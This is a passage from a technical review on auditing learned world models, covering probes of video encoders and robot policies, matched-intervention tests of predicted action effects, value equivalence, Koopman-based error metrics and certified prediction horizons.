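The study also found a weak probe result that could have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model ignored drag. The linear probe for drag had an R² of only 0.12 when the finger was in contact with the object. But when the same model predicted how objects would glide freely, the predicted glides got shorter as drag increased, at almost exactly the true rate.

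### Physical quantities inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two kinds of large video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. In the larger networks, probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones about a third of the way through. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%, then fell again toward the output. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction of motion only from about a third of the way through. An auditor who probes only the last layer could therefore miss a quantity that the network represents clearly in earlier layers.

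Joseph and colleagues found that direction could be decoded from many parts of the latent space. They trained a probe, removed the latent direction it had found, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until probes could no longer recover direction. This took 40 to 50 rounds at the transition and up to 80 near the output. A single w is therefore only one of many possible readouts. Two probes can give the same values on recorded states but weight the modes of a fitted operator differently, and so give different long-range predictions. It would be sensible to run the mode formula with several probes and report only the results they have in common.

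Kneifl and colleagues studied generators that turn noise into video step by step. A probe on the activations could already recover a rolling ball's speed and direction when the input was still so noisy that a probe on it did no better than chance. The information was concentrated around the object, and using the 1% to 2% of image patches there gave better estimates than averaging over all of them. Averaging over a whole image, as many probing studies do, can therefore hide a quantity that the activations encode.

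### OpenVLA and the Koopman argument for probing

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) combines Koopman theory with probes. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter robot policy that maps images and instructions to arm movements and has no explicit world model. Once the policy is fixed, the robot and its surroundings form a system without free actions. Molinari and colleagues use the network's activations as a dictionary for extended DMD. They prove that, with enough data and enough activations, a linear map from the activations can predict any observable of the system a fixed number of steps ahead.

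The theorem assumes that the policy's image embedding determines the next embedding, that the system has settled into a statistically steady pattern, and that the activations belong to a complete set of independent functions. Any other dictionary that met these conditions would work as well. The theorem explains why a linear probe might succeed, but it isn't evidence that OpenVLA has learned how the world behaves.

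The experiments used 400 episodes of simulated household tasks. The probes predicted the change in the embedding rather than the future embedding, which is so similar to the current one that a high score would mean little. The best probes had an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 thirty steps ahead. They beat probes trained on the current embedding alone in every setting, and nonlinear probes were never significantly better than linear ones.

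The comparison favors the activations more than it appears to, because 12 of the 16 best probes also received the embedding. The result also has a simpler explanation than a world model. The activations contain the policy's next movement, such as moving the arm left, and the probe itself can learn how that movement will change the camera image. Testing this explanation would require a baseline that receives the embedding and the chosen action.

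### Readable quantities that do not improve predictions

The most common criticism of probing is that a network may contain a quantity without using it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) give unusually clear evidence of this in *JEPA-x*. They trained three versions of LeWorldModel on 22 combinations of objects and tasks. One learned from video alone, and another also had to output the scene's physical state. The third, JEPA-x, had to predict the future of both the video and a learned encoding of the physical state, from either one. They then froze each encoder and trained a new transition on it. Drift is the new transition's rollout error relative to the error from predicting no change.

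| Version | R² for object position | Drift | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| With state output | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

The probe can't distinguish the first version from the third, although the third has less than one-third of the first's drift and completes far more tasks. The second version's failure to improve is weaker evidence, because an R² of 0.978 leaves little room for improvement. In a separate cube task, the state output raised R² from the video-only model's 0.879 to 0.983, reduced drift from 0.507 to 0.393 and raised success from 64.9% to 70.2%. Making a quantity readable therefore sometimes helps, but the forecasts still need to be tested.

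In PhyLatent, Zeng and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to make the physical state recoverable from its current and predicted latent states. Planning success rose from 69.67% to 80.67% on the cube task and from 83.17% to 96.33% on TwoRoom, but fell from 82.33% to 67.17% on Reacher, where a two-joint arm must match a target pose. Because these results measure planning rather than probe accuracy, they show only that training a model to make the physical state recoverable can make an agent worse at its task.

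A different criticism is that a model can predict accurately, and even support accurate probes, while its picture of the world is incoherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually recover the current intersection. But models trained on efficient routes often continued two routes differently even when both had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The street map implied by their predictions contained roads that do not exist, and forced detours made the models much less reliable.

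In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they fine-tuned it to output the forces between the bodies, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fit its outputs changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

World-model auditors can use the taxi study's test by bringing the environment to the same state through two different action sequences and checking that the model makes the same predictions after both. Probing one state at a time would not reveal any inconsistency between the predictions.

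### Editing the latent state

The best reply to the charge that a quantity is readable but unused is to change it and see what happens. To raise a probe's estimate by δ with the smallest possible change to the latent state, the auditor replaces z with

z + δw/‖w‖²

and rolls the model forward. If a second probe v reads another quantity, a linear transition predicts that the edit will change it by δ(v·Aᵏw)/‖w‖² after k steps. In a neural transition, the auditor has to run the rollout twice and compare.

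The smallest edit may produce a latent state that no real situation would. In the two-variable system, raising the coordinate x₁² from 1 to 2 without changing x₁ produces an impossible state, and the model's response to that state is little evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves. Using Σw/(w·Σw) in place of w/‖w‖², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the latent states, also changes the other coordinates in the way they usually vary with the probed quantity in the data. This makes the edit more realistic but less specific, since it changes correlated quantities too.

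In the video encoders, Joseph and colleagues found that editing along a single probe direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees from the target. Editing along all the directions they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result because it measures the effect on another readout rather than on a prediction. They obtained stronger evidence by suppressing short-range attention around the transition. In the most severe test, R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while ordinary image recognition hardly changed.

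Kneifl and colleagues edited a video-generating model along the probe's direction, which reversed the way an object rolled. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that adding a single vector to the hidden states reliably shifts a video model's ratings of physical plausibility. The OpenVLA probes lack evidence from such edits so far, because Molinari and colleagues averaged over the image patches and so could not write an edit back into the network.

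A successful edit shows that the model uses a quantity, but not that the model uses it correctly. One PokeWorld model had an almost perfect readout of drag, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

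## Comparing predicted and real effects of actions

A probe can read a quantity correctly from the current latent state even though the transition then moves that quantity the wrong way, as happened with drag in the PokeWorld model. A matched intervention tests for this directly. The auditor takes the same actions from the same start in the environment and in the model, then compares how much the quantity changes in each.

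This test needs no linear model. When an agent acts, the environment has one Koopman operator for each action a:

(K<sub>a</sub>q)(x) = the average value of q one step after the agent takes action a in state x.

The model has its own version of this operator. Its transition also maps a state and an action to a next state, from which a probe can read q. An auditor can therefore compare the two operators on a few chosen quantities without fitting a matrix to either.

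An action has an effect only relative to some other action, and *DWM* (2026) uses a zero action as the baseline. It holds the history fixed, replaces the current action with zero, and calls the resulting latent change the world's effect. The action's effect is the actual latent change minus the world's effect. This split is a definition and does not assume that the two effects add up physically. Zero is not always the natural baseline, since a robot arm with zero torque may drop what it holds.

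### Value equivalence and its limits

Developers more often check whether a model predicts reward and value, the discounted sum of future rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. For a policy π and a function v of the state, the Bellman update is

(T<sub>π</sub>v)(s) = E[r + γv(s')],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s' the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

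As the sets of functions and policies grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound that still allows up to 36,000 of these when a model must give correct updates for ten independent functions under four independent policies.

That freedom is useful to a developer because the model can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021). It is a problem for an auditor, who may need to check those aspects. DeepKoCo has the same problem because it is trained on cost alone and can leave out a bystander's position.

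A model trained for value equivalence may still predict values incorrectly. MuZero, a game-playing agent, trains its model only to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared such models with the real environments of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Value errors grew with the horizon, even for the policy that had collected the training data, and were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose. When the planner searched without guidance from the learned policy, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

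### Operator-on-F

In July 2026, Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, proposed a test on a wider set of observables, F. The model encodes the start of a recorded segment and rolls forward k steps under the recorded actions, which gives a predicted latent state ẑ. The encoder also turns the real outcome into a latent state z'. For each observable φ in F, the error is

e = |φ(ẑ) − φ(z')| / σ,

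where σ is the standard deviation of φ(z') across all segments. The final score is the root mean square of e over observables and segments.

Dividing by σ puts all observables on one scale. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts the average outcome scores 1. A model that repeats the starting value scores about 1.4 if the starting value and the outcome are uncorrelated.

Vakalis applied the test with k = 5 to five released sizes of TD-MPC2, each trained on 80 tasks. The test used the cheetah-run task, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast. The Bellman residual in the table is the unnormalized error in the value update.

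| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

The rank correlation with return is −0.90 for operator error, −0.30 for reward error and −0.10 for the Bellman residual. Only the 5-million and 48-million models are out of order when ranked by operator error.

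With only five models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation this strong about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orderings). Vakalis reports a 95% interval of −0.90 to −0.70, but it comes from resampling the recorded segments, so it doesn't reflect the small number of models.

The returns are also very low on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Even the best model barely gets the agent to run, so the ranking compares five models that all perform poorly. The largest model collapsed only on this task. On four related tasks, it planned competently and had low operator errors, with returns of roughly 800 to 930 on two of them.

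The most important caveat is that the advantage on this sweep came mostly from normalization, not from the extra observables. When Vakalis divided the reward and value errors by their own spread, as operator-on-F does, the reward error alone had a rank correlation of −0.90 with return, and the reward and value errors together had −1.00. The extra observables were the model's own reward and value predictions and the 16 directions in which its latent states varied most, not physical quantities.

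Vakalis returned to the sweep in an August paper, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which calls the largest model's reward fit "near-best". This conflicts with the July table, where that model's reward error is 0.091, the worst of the five and about three times the best. By that table, reward error did identify the model that failed, although it ranked the other four badly. The sweep therefore only weakly supports the August paper's broader claim that reward fit does not reveal wrong dynamics.

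Operator-on-F is more useful for models that have no reward or value head. Vakalis compared three LeWorldModel runs with a TD-MPC2 model on cheetah-run, using probes for the same observables (the robot's sensor readings and the reward).

| Comparison | LeWorldModel | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.384 | 0.840 |
| Small nonlinear probes | 0.494 | 0.997 |
| Repeating the starting value | 1.33 | 1.40 |

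LeWorldModel's error was less than half of TD-MPC2's, and TD-MPC2 did little better than predicting the average. The gap grew slightly when Vakalis kept only the seven observables that the probes could decode accurately in both models. However, LeWorldModel covers the five steps in a single prediction, while TD-MPC2 predicts one step at a time, so TD-MPC2's errors have more chances to accumulate.

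### Three gates

A high operator error has two possible causes. The latent state may lack the quantity, or the transition may move it wrongly. The August paper separates these with an audit in three stages, or gates:

1. **Is the quantity readable?** Train a probe on encoded real states and test it on starts it has not seen.
2. **Is the real effect resolvable?** Take different actions in the environment, encode the real outcomes, and check whether the probe detects the differences between them.
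3. **Does the imagined effect match?** Run the same actions through the model and apply the same probe to the predicted outcomes. Compare the model's error with the error from predicting no effect, and with the probe's error on the real outcomes.

The second gate is needed because an action can change a quantity by much less than the quantity normally varies. If speeds vary by 1 m/s and the probe is typically wrong by 0.3 m/s, the probe has a high R² of 0.91, but it will usually miss the effect of an action that changes the speed by 0.1 m/s. A model that fails either of the first two gates is not evaluated on the third.

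Vakalis first checked the procedure on ten synthetic cases with known answers, including missing information, wrong dynamics and shuffled actions, and it handled all ten correctly. The main audit measured the cheetah's torso speed after five steps in 96 test groups, each with three starts and six matched contrasts between actions. Vakalis had already fixed the probes and thresholds on 48 other groups.

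The table includes two further experiments. PreJEPA is a set of five predictors that share a frozen, pretrained image encoder. In Finger Spin, a simulated finger spins a hinged object, and the quantity is the hinge's speed. A failure counts as severe if the predicted-effect R² and the top of its 95% interval are both below zero.

| Task and model | Readable, R² | Real effect, R² | Predicted effect, R² | Severe failures |
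|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 | 1 of 3 |

On the cheetah task, all three LeWorldModel checkpoints passed the first two gates but failed the third. Their predicted effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. If predicting no effect gives an R² of zero, an R² of −6.33 means a squared error about seven times the error from predicting no effect.

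The transition responded to the actions, and its predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in much the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that the speed probe reads was nearly orthogonal to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Torso speed is a single number, so "orthogonal" here must mean that the predicted speed changes were almost unrelated to the real ones across the set of contrasts.

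### A latent change that is mostly right

To reproduce this pattern in a small example, suppose the latent state has two coordinates, one for posture and one for speed, and the auditor tries two opposite actions.

| Action | Real change (posture, speed) | Predicted change (posture, speed) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | 0.98 |
| Push back | (−4, 1) | (−4, −2) | 0.76 |

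The average cosine is 0.87. The total squared error is 10, compared with 34 for predicting no change. This gives an R² of 0.71 for the whole latent state, which would satisfy a developer who looked only at that score.

All of the error is in the speed coordinate, where predicting no change gives a squared error of 2. The R² for speed is therefore 1 − 10/2 = −4. A planner using the model to slow the robot down would push back, which actually speeds the robot up.

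If predicted effects are g times as large as the real ones and unrelated to them, the squared error is 1 + g² times that of predicting no effect, and R² is −g². For the reported factors of 1.7 and 2.6, this gives −2.9 and −6.8, close to the range that Vakalis measured. The wrong direction and excess size of the predicted effects can therefore account for nearly all of the failure.

The cheetah result is weakest at the second gate, where the probe explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in real effects, even when given the real outcomes. The probe was also trained on encoded states, so it may be inaccurate on predicted states that differ slightly from the encoder's output. The most severe results came from the experiment with the weakest probe. On Finger Spin, where the probe captured real effects well, two of the three LeWorldModel runs predicted effects better than a constant prediction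 of zero would.

### Why the two tests disagree

LeWorldModel beat TD-MPC2 on operator-on-F, but models of the same family failed the matched-intervention audit. Vakalis concludes that the tests measure different properties. The results can differ because operator-on-F scores the whole outcome, most of which may follow from the starting state, while the audit subtracts what the outcomes have in common and scores only the difference that the action makes.

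A model can have a low operator error and still predict the effects of actions badly. Suppose the choice of action accounts for a standard deviation of 0.1 in an outcome whose total standard deviation is 1. If a model predicts everything else perfectly, but its action effects are unrelated to the real ones and twice as large, its effect R² is −4. Its operator error is only 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, which is lower than LeWorldModel's 0.384. Operator error is also averaged over many observables, while effect R² is computed for one.

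LeWorldModel's training puts little emphasis on predicting speed accurately. Maes and colleagues minimize the squared error in predicting the next latent state and add a term that pushes the latent states toward equal variance in all 192 directions. A single direction then carries about 0.5% of the variance, and no reward term gives speed extra weight. Hansen and colleagues do use reward in training TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value together.

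Vakalis audited three independently trained TD-MPC2 runs, and every one failed at the first or second gate. The audit therefore gave no verdict on their predicted effects and does not show that TD-MPC2 passes the second test. In a separate exploratory comparison, the released 317-million-parameter model had an accurate readout but extreme errors in its predicted effects of actions.

### Milder failures

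The PreJEPA predictors made a different mistake from LeWorldModel's. They shrank the effect on speed almost to zero, so they did about as well as predicting no effect. An agent that planned with such a model would see little difference between a good action and a bad one. On Finger Spin, predictions from three training runs of the same architecture ranged from severely wrong to moderately useful. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one training run holds for another, even if the developer changed only the random seed.

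Every model in the table had a larger error on its predicted outcomes than the probe had on the real outcomes. This gap is the study's most consistent finding. The severe pattern may be much less common.

The results also depend on the choice of test situations. Vakalis ran the LeWorldModel and PreJEPA checkpoints and the released TD-MPC2 models on the same starts and actions, and found no consistent ranking of architectures. With starts from a trained policy, LeWorldModel did not pass the second gate. A 19-million-parameter TD-MPC2 model was more accurate than a prediction of no change on starts from a trained policy, but less accurate on random starts.

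### Which part of the latent state to read

Some models have several places to attach a probe. At each step, DreamerV3 computes logits (scores) for a set of categories, turns them into probabilities, and draws a random sample. It then combines the sample with a deterministic recurrent state. Vakalis tried to read the current task quantities from six of these representations at four checkpoints.

| Representation | Checkpoints passed, of 4 |
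|---|---|
| Logits | 4 |
| Probabilities | 2 |
| Random sample | 0 |
| Most likely category | 0 |
| Recurrent state | 0 |
| Recurrent state and sample together | 0 |

In a follow-up study, averaging up to 1,024 samples did not match the logits, likely because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. With two categories, a linear probe can easily tell apart logit differences of 4 and 6, but these correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998.

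An auditor who probed only the sample would have concluded that DreamerV3 doesn't represent the quantity. But the rollout passes the sample forward, not the logits, so information readable in the logits may not reach the next step. Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's predicted effects.

### Evidence from other groups

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) ran a similar test on Push-T. They saved the simulator's full state, ran the simulator from that state once with a five-step action sequence and once with zero action, and compared the difference between the two outcomes with the model's prediction. Their control was a LeWorldModel fine-tuned on both outcomes as separate examples.

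Over all test pairs, the control's predicted latent effects had a cosine of about 0.67 with the real ones. On the pairs where the block moved, decoding the predicted effects into block displacement gave a cosine of −0.19 and an error close to that of predicting no movement. Decoding the real latent effects in the same way gave a cosine of 0.71 to 0.75, so the latent states contained information that the transition did not predict. The cheetah task showed the same pattern, but with a much worse readout. In a separate robot-pushing task, two latent directions accounted for about 99.8% of the decoded physical error.

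Resani and Shi then trained the model on the difference between the two outcomes. This raised the cosine from −0.19 to 0.23, which is still poor. The choice of training actions mattered more. On a test set of natural expert movements, training the control on similar movements raised its cosine from 0.35 to 0.75, and adding the loss on differences raised it to 0.80. With the original training actions, the same loss lowered the cosine on this test set from 0.35 to 0.24. A developer can improve predicted effects, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of action.

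The test can also hold the outcome fixed and vary the action. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched near each recorded action for another action whose predicted outcome was closer to the recorded outcome. They often found one, but carrying it out led farther from the recorded outcome. This has to happen in a deterministic simulator, because the recorded action reproduces the recorded outcome exactly.

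Their planning results are better evidence. They added a training penalty that applies when such alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions. On a strict version of TwoRoom, the success rate rose from 73.8% to 79.4% for LeWorldModel and from 82.0% to 95.8% for a related model. On a strict cube task, the rates rose less, from 30.8% to 34.0% and from 66.2% to 72.4%, respectively.

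An auditor can find out how much of a model's later error comes from a bad intermediate state by correcting that state and continuing the rollout. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced part of a model's internal state during a rollout with values computed from the real observation, then let the model continue alone. For a model of the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The correction still helped at that point, but the transition had introduced new errors.

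Exact matched interventions require a simulator that can restart from a saved state. On a real robot, the auditor has to repeat each action from similar starting states and compare the average outcomes. If an action's effect is a fifth as large as the random variation between trials, the auditor needs about 200 trials of each action to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the effect.

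### What a linear transition would add

A linear transition provides a formula for each predicted effect. In the additive form, changing the first of k actions by δ changes a linear readout c by c·Aᵏ⁻¹Bδ, which the auditor can calculate without running rollouts. In the bilinear form, the effect for a given start and plan is a product of matrices. With a neural transition, the auditor has to run a pair of rollouts to find each effect.

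When a model gives each action's effect explicitly, an engineer can check the effects for implausible signs or sizes and save expensive experiments for the actions that matter most. To refute the additive form, the engineer needs only two starting states from which the same action has clearly different real effects.

The effects given by B can still be wrong. In the two-action example, the wrong predictions are exactly those of an additive model with B = (4, 2), where pushing forward is u = 1 and pushing back is u = −1. Under this B, reversing the push reverses its predicted effect on speed. In the environment, both pushes raise the speed by 1, which no fixed B can reproduce. The best B for these two actions is (4, 0), which predicts no effect on speed. A model that encodes the action as the pair (u, u²) would get both effects right, but the auditor would have to try both pushes in the environment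 to learn that the extra term is needed.

Likewise, a matrix that accurately fits LeWorldModel's transition will reproduce the model's errors about speed. It can still pass every residual test, because those tests compare its output with the next states the network predicts.

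## Estimating how many steps ahead a prediction can be trusted

A transition that predicts each action's effect almost perfectly still makes a small error at every step. These errors accumulate over a rollout, so an auditable prediction needs a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead it can be trusted. Several papers from 2026 calculate horizons or offer related guarantees, but some of these guarantees describe only the model and would hold even if its physics were wrong.

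### The multi-step error bound

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by at most κ and adds at most δ of new error. From a starting error e₀,

e₁ ≤ κe₀ + δ

e₂ ≤ κ(κe₀ + δ) + δ = κ²e₀ + δ(1 + κ)

and, after H steps,

e<sub>H</sub> ≤ κᴴe₀ + δ(1 + κ + … + κᴴ⁻¹) = κᴴe₀ + δ(1 − κᴴ)/(1 − κ).

If κ = 1, the last term is δH. The table assumes the start state is exact and sets the largest acceptable error at 0.5.

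| κ | Bound after 64 steps, δ = 0.01 | Horizon, δ = 0.01 | Horizon, δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.19 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0.64 | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| 1.05 | 4.3 | 25 steps | 36 steps |

Halving the error per step doubles the horizon at κ = 1 but adds only 11 steps at κ = 1.05. At κ = 0.95 the error bound never exceeds δ/(1 − κ) = 0.2. The prediction can still stop being useful, because a transition that shrinks errors by 5% per step may also shrink the information about the initial state. After 64 steps, a mode that decays at this rate keeps less than 4% of its initial size.

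The bound requires δ to be the largest error anywhere along the rollout, not the average. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* divides the error of a Koopman fit into estimation error from limited or noisy data, numerical error, and projection error from using only finitely many observables. More data reduces only the estimation error.

One way to avoid compounding errors is to fit a separate matrix for each horizon, as *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) does. A 20-step prediction then takes one matrix multiplication instead of 20. But the auditor can no longer explain the whole rollout using the powers and eigenvalues of a single matrix.

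### Why the spectral radius is not enough

It is tempting to use the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, as κ. This matrix shows why that can fail:

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| next z₁ | 0.9 | 10 |
| next z₂ | 0 | 0.9 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every error eventually decays to zero. The k-th power of the matrix has 0.9ᵏ on the diagonal and 10k(0.9ᵏ⁻¹) above it. An error of 1 in z₂ therefore causes an error of 10 in z₁ after one step and 38.7 after nine. The error in z₁ doesn't fall below 1 until step 63.

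Errors introduced at each step grow in the same way, so the correct bound replaces each κⁱ with ‖Aⁱ‖, the largest factor by which i steps can stretch any error. With κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the formula using κⁱ gives a bound of 0.10 after 64 steps, but an error of 0.01 in z₂ at every step produces an error of 9.9 in z₁.

The matrix is non-normal, so its eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in its entries, as they were in the cat-map example. Changing the zero in the lower left to 0.001 raises the spectral radius from 0.9 to 1, so the predicted stability of a fitted matrix may depend on one tiny entry.

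The Kreiss constant measures the potential for temporary growth:

𝒦(A) = sup (|z| − 1)‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖, over all complex z with |z| > 1.

According to *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026), the largest growth over any number of steps lies between 𝒦 and e·n·𝒦 for an n × n matrix. In the example, 𝒦 is about 25, so the peak lies between about 25 and 136. With 64 latent coordinates, the upper limit is 174 times the lower one. For a fixed matrix of that size, computing ‖Aᵏ‖ directly at every step of the planned horizon is easier.

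*SALSA-RL* (2025) computes the spectral radius of a reinforcement learning agent's linear latent dynamics and then, if it is below 1, the Kreiss constant. The dynamics matrix changes during a run, so the results describe local behavior and do not guarantee how many steps ahead a prediction can be trusted.

Some parameterizations rule out temporary growth. In a diagonal transition like that of Mondal and colleagues, ‖Aᵏ‖ equals the k-th power of the spectral radius. The same is true in *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the latent state into pairs of coordinates. At each step, the transition rotates each pair and multiplies its length by a learned radius between fixed limits.

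The rest of the model can still amplify errors. Li and colleagues include a bilinear action term, which can add up to L times the current error at each step in the region the rollouts visit. For two rollouts with the same actions, they prove the bound above with κ = ρ + L, where ρ is the largest radius. If ρ = 0.95 and L = 0.1, then κ = 1.05, and the 64-step bound rises from 0.19 to 4.3. They therefore describe their result as local, not as a proof that the whole system is stable. The choice of radius also affects accuracy (see the next section).

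A bound on latent error still has to be converted into physical units. For a linear probe with weights w, the error in the predicted quantity is at most ‖w‖ times the latent error, plus the probe's own error. A nonlinear decoder needs a separate bound on how much it can stretch distances.

### Stability built into the model

Dadwal, in *Provably Stable Neural Dynamics via Koopman Operator Certificates* (2026), goes further and makes every latent mode decay. The transition is the matrix exponential of a generator

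G = −S + A,

where S is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues and A is skew-symmetric, so that Aᵀ = −A. In continuous time, dz/dt = Gz, and therefore

d‖z‖²/dt = 2zᵀGz = −2zᵀSz,

because zᵀAz is always zero. The right-hand side is negative unless z = 0. The latent state shrinks at every moment, and so does the gap between two rollouts. This rules out temporary growth even if G is non-normal.

Dadwal proves that predictions in the original variables stay bounded too, if the encoder and decoder never stretch or compress distances by more than fixed factors. On four test systems, the predictions stayed bounded while those of unconstrained models diverged.

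*Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar generator, −½QᵀQ plus a skew-symmetric matrix, and lets both parts depend on conditions such as ground friction. The linear part needs no stability check after training. But the model adds a neural correction to it, so the generator's form alone does not guarantee that the whole model is stable.

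Dadwal's latent guarantee holds for any parameter values, including the random ones before training, so it establishes a property of the model but provides no evidence about the world. If the tilt of an unsupported pole grows by 10% per step, a tilt of 0.01 becomes 0.17 after 30 steps. A model with Dadwal's generator and a latent state proportional to tilt would predict less than 0.01, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the pole rights itself.

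A more flexible encoder that meets Dadwal's condition does not solve this. Every rollout converges to the same latent state, so the model cannot predict that one pole falls left and another falls right, as with the object on the ridge. Dadwal also proves a theorem about when a strictly stable model cannot capture a system exactly.

Constraining the learned model to be stable makes sense when the auditor already knows that the real system settles. *Learning Stable Models for Prediction and Control* (2020) proves that if a region contains a resting point that attracts nearby states, an exact Koopman model of the dynamics there must have only decaying modes. Otherwise it is better to estimate the spectrum from the data without the constraint. In *Koopman Operator for Stability Analysis*, Tang and Ye (2026) choose observables for which, under certain smoothness conditions, the spectrum lies inside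 the unit circle when the resting point is stable and leaves the circle when the point loses stability. They combine this with a probabilistic error bound on the learned operator. Data can refute the resulting stability certificate, so it is much more informative than one that holds by construction.

### A certificate that can abstain

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) bases a predictability certificate on symmetry and the growth rate of small errors. A model is equivariant if, for example, rotating the scene rotates its prediction in the same way. If the encoder, the transition and the environment share symmetries that preserve distances in latent space, the prediction error is the same under every combination of those symmetries. In one experiment, checking six basic symmetries covered all 64 combinations. A known error therefore also applies to new situations related by these symmetries,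 but that error may be large.

The horizon depends on the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average growth per step in the logarithm of a tiny error. An initial error ε reaches a tolerance τ after roughly

T = log(τ/ε)/λ

steps. With λ = 0.049, which corresponds to κ = 1.05, an error of 0.001 takes about 127 steps to reach 0.5. Measuring the start state ten times as accurately adds only 47 steps.

An average rate does not guarantee a limit on the error, so Wang searches for another way to measure the error's size, which may vary from state to state, such that no single step stretches a tiny error by more than a factor Λ. If converting to and from ordinary length adds at most a factor C, an initial error ε grows to at most CΛᵀε after T steps. In the 2 × 2 matrix above, multiplying z₂ by 100 reduces the largest one-step growth from 10.1 to 0.951, with C = 100. This bounds the total growth at step nine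 by a factor of 64, compared with the true peak of 38.7.

Wang's calculation uses only the Jacobian of the learned model, and a diagnostic detects when the bound will be loose. For a network trained on Arnold's cat map, the certified growth rate was 17% to 26% above the true one. On the Hénon map, another standard chaotic system, the certified rate was 3.16 times the true one, so the method did not certify a horizon and instead used a statistical estimate of 10 steps, compared with a true horizon of 13. In 36 tests on the four main systems, no reported horizon exceeded the true one.

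The method also abstained on the Lorenz, Rössler and 40-variable Lorenz-96 systems. Contacts are another difficulty. In Push-T, small errors neither grow nor shrink much on average, and local growth rates explained only 2% of the variation in the measured horizons. The certificate is therefore unlikely to help much in auditing a robot that handles objects.

Even where it applies, the certificate covers only the growth of a small start-state error inside the model. It does not include δ, because you cannot tell from a model's Jacobian that its friction is wrong. The certificate can also misstate how fast errors grow in the real system. On Lorenz-96, an ordinary network predicted single steps accurately but overestimated the fastest growth rate about threefold. A network with the system's symmetry built in recovered nearly all the growth rates (R² of 0.98 to 0.99). Wang warns that error bars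 would not reveal the ordinary network's mistake, because they can be narrow around a wrong value.

Wang used each network's horizon to schedule up to a fixed number of new observations for the same forecaster. The forecast error exceeded the tolerance in 10% of steps with the symmetric network's schedule and 63% with the ordinary network's (medians over 20 runs). The ordinary network's horizon was too short, so the agent used up its observations early.

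### The gap between data and planner

The bounds above all need an estimate of error, which developers usually measure on recorded data. But a planner searches for actions that may lead to states the data doesn't cover. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates the resulting loss to one quantity, the error in the predicted cost of a plan.

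Let D(u) be the true cost of an action sequence u, such as the final distance from the goal, and let D̂(u) be its predicted cost. The planner chooses û, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, but u\* is truly the best. Let g be the largest difference between D̂ and D over all the candidates. Then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u\*) + g ≤ D(u\*) + 2g.

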